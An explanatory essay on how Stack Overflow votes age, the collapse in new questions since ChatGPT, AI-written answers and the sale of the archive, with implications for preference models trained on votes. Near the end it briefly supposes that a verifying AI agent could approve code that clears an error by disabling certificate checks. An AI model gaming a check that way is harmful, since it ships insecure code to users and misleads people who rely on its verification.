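Votes should track correctness better in mathematics than in most subjects. Readers can check a proof line by line without installing anything, and a valid proof stays valid. But readers can also upvote a proof without following every step, and the proof checks that Spangher and colleagues tried barely predicted which answers askers accepted. In a direct test, mathematicians would grade pairs of answers for correctness without seeing the votes.

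### Using the dates of votes

To address ageing answers, Stack Overflow offers an optional Trending sort that gives more weight to recent votes, so a newer answer can rank above one with a higher vote total. The sort doesn't change the vote totals in the data dump.

A developer can calculate something similar from the vote dates in the dump. One simple method halves a vote's weight after every period of length h:

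weighted score = sum of v × 2^(−age / h)

Here v is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. With h set to two years, 47 upvotes from ten years ago count as about 1.5 and 12 upvotes from last year count as about 8.5, which reverses the order of the two answers.

The best value of h depends on the subject. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, had the highest rate of flagged answers in Zhang and colleagues' study, so votes on Node.js answers should probably lose weight quickly. There is little reason to discount old votes in mathematics. For software with clear version numbers, a developer could instead count only the votes cast since a particular release.

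Both methods leave fewer effective votes on each page, so more of the labels depend on chance. They also can't remove the advantage an old answer gets from still being at the top when recent voters see it.

Developers can also find outdated answers by searching comments for words like "deprecated". In Zhang and colleagues' sample, about three in four matches pointed to answers that were in fact outdated. A developer could add the posting date or software version to the text of these answers instead of deleting them. A model could then learn that a method belongs to an older version, which would help people who still run that version.

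### The fall in new questions

Recent votes can correct old totals only if people keep voting. Cornelißen reports the number of new questions on Stack Overflow for several months since ChatGPT appeared.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |

The count had reached 808 by 24 October 2026, which suggests a total of around 1,000 for that month. The figures exclude deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably steeper.

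According to Slashdot, Stack Overflow users posted over 64% fewer questions and answers in April 2025 than a year earlier, and over 90% fewer than in April 2020. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024), an early comparison of activity before and after ChatGPT's release, found 22% fewer answers and 26% fewer questions with an accepted answer.

The best evidence on votes covers the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, counted the votes each post received in its first five weeks and found no detectable change in the average. If the average has stayed the same since then, total votes on new posts have fallen about as fast as the number of new posts. Older pages still collect votes, but mostly on older questions.

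### How much of the fall is due to chatbots

Activity on Stack Overflow began to decline long before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that weekly posts fell from roughly 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Six months after ChatGPT's release, there were about 40,000 posts a week.

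Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from the existing trend. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Before ChatGPT's release, activity on all of the sites had followed similar trends. By the end of April 2023, Stack Overflow's activity was about 25% lower than this comparison predicted. The average reduction over the six months was 15%. For questions alone it was 10%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

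The researchers consider 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably also reduced activity on the comparison sites. They cite a parallel study, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, which used a different method and found a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks.

Neither estimate covers the much larger fall since then. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend theirs because better chatbots had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, leaving no unaffected sites for comparison.

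Monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell by an average of about 7% a year between March 2014 and November 2022. If that rate had continued, the site would have received roughly 80,000 questions in September 2026 instead of 969. Chatbots and coding agents are the obvious explanation for most of the difference. In the company's 2026 survey, quoted by Slashdot, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Other causes, such as strict moderation and the departure of people who used to answer, may have added to the fall.

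Studies disagree about who left first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell much less than posts by people with some experience, while the parallel study found a sharp drop among newcomers. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which high-reputation users withdrew at an accelerating rate. If experts are leaving, the sites are also losing some of their best-informed voters on new answers.

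### Which questions remain

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model classify 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT's release to less than 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Questions also shifted from topics that had been common on the site before the release to rarer ones.

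New votes therefore come from a different mix of questions. Basic questions about a new library, which once attracted many voters, now mostly go to chatbots in private. Hard questions on rare topics are useful to model developers because models are more likely to get them wrong, but each answer will probably get fewer votes because fewer readers can judge it and fewer are likely to find the page.

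### Answers written with AI

Five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers generated by it. Moderators said the answers read well, were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Kabir and colleagues' participants also had trouble noticing errors in fluent text. Futurism's *Stack Underflow* reports that the ban continued even as the company adopted AI elsewhere.

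Some people seem to have used chatbots anyway. Liu counted 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers from sites other than Stack Overflow. From spring 2023 to March 2024, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. For comparison, Liu also made 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies, and none rose more than about 7%.

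Use of these words rose by about 29% compared with ordinary words on the third of sites where users edited answers least, but didn't rise on the most edited third. The same pattern appeared among answers that nobody had edited, so editors removing chatbot phrases can't fully explain the difference. Liu suggests that people on heavily edited sites may have used chatbots less, but has no direct data on chatbot use. The percentages measure vocabulary, not how many answers chatbots wrote.

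Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, compared Stack Overflow users who had mostly asked questions in the year before ChatGPT with those who had mostly answered them. They had GPT-3.5 answer a sample of 54,575 questions and measured how closely users' answers resembled its answers. After ChatGPT's release, the habitual askers posted more answers, and these became more similar to GPT-3.5's, but a smaller share of them was accepted than before. The regular answerers posted less, but a larger share of their answers was accepted.

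Acceptance may therefore have filtered out some weak AI-assisted answers. The habitual askers might also have been less successful because they were answering questions outside their expertise. The data end in November 2023, and answers from current models are much harder to distinguish from good human ones.

A developer who wants only human writing could discard everything posted after November 2022, but would lose nearly all votes on newer technology. Votes on AI-written answers could help preference models trained on forum votes, which have seen little machine-written text, if the data dump marked those answers. However, the ban on AI-written answers gives users a strong reason not to disclose that they used AI.

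### Selling the archive

As activity on the site has fallen, the company has found other buyers for what its users wrote. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow in 2024 to bring the site's knowledge into its models. An advertisement on Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) offers AI developers Stack Data Licensing, described as "decades of verified, technical knowledge".

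On the public site, that verification comes mainly from votes, acceptance, comments and edits. These are good reasons to prefer a Stack Overflow answer to a random web page. They don't show that anyone has checked the code for security or tested it with current software, so a developer who buys the data still has to do both.

The company is also testing Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents can share solutions and verify them. An agent can run code before endorsing it, which many human voters don't do. This could provide newer evidence about which answers work, but an agent that only checks whether an error disappears would approve code that removes the error by switching off certificate checks.

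### What is left for recent technology

At September 2026's rate, Stack Overflow would receive about 11,600 questions a year across all programming languages and libraries. If more than half of them get only one answer, as in Wang and colleagues' data, fewer than 5,800 a year could supply a preference pair, compared with the roughly 15 million pairs WorldPM used.

A library released in 2026 may therefore have only a few questions with competing answers, and many of those answers will have one or two votes. A preference model can still apply what it learned from older votes, such as a preference for code that addresses the question, but it can't learn from those votes which of the new library's commands are correct. When the new library replaces an older one, the old votes can lead the model to prefer methods that no longer work.
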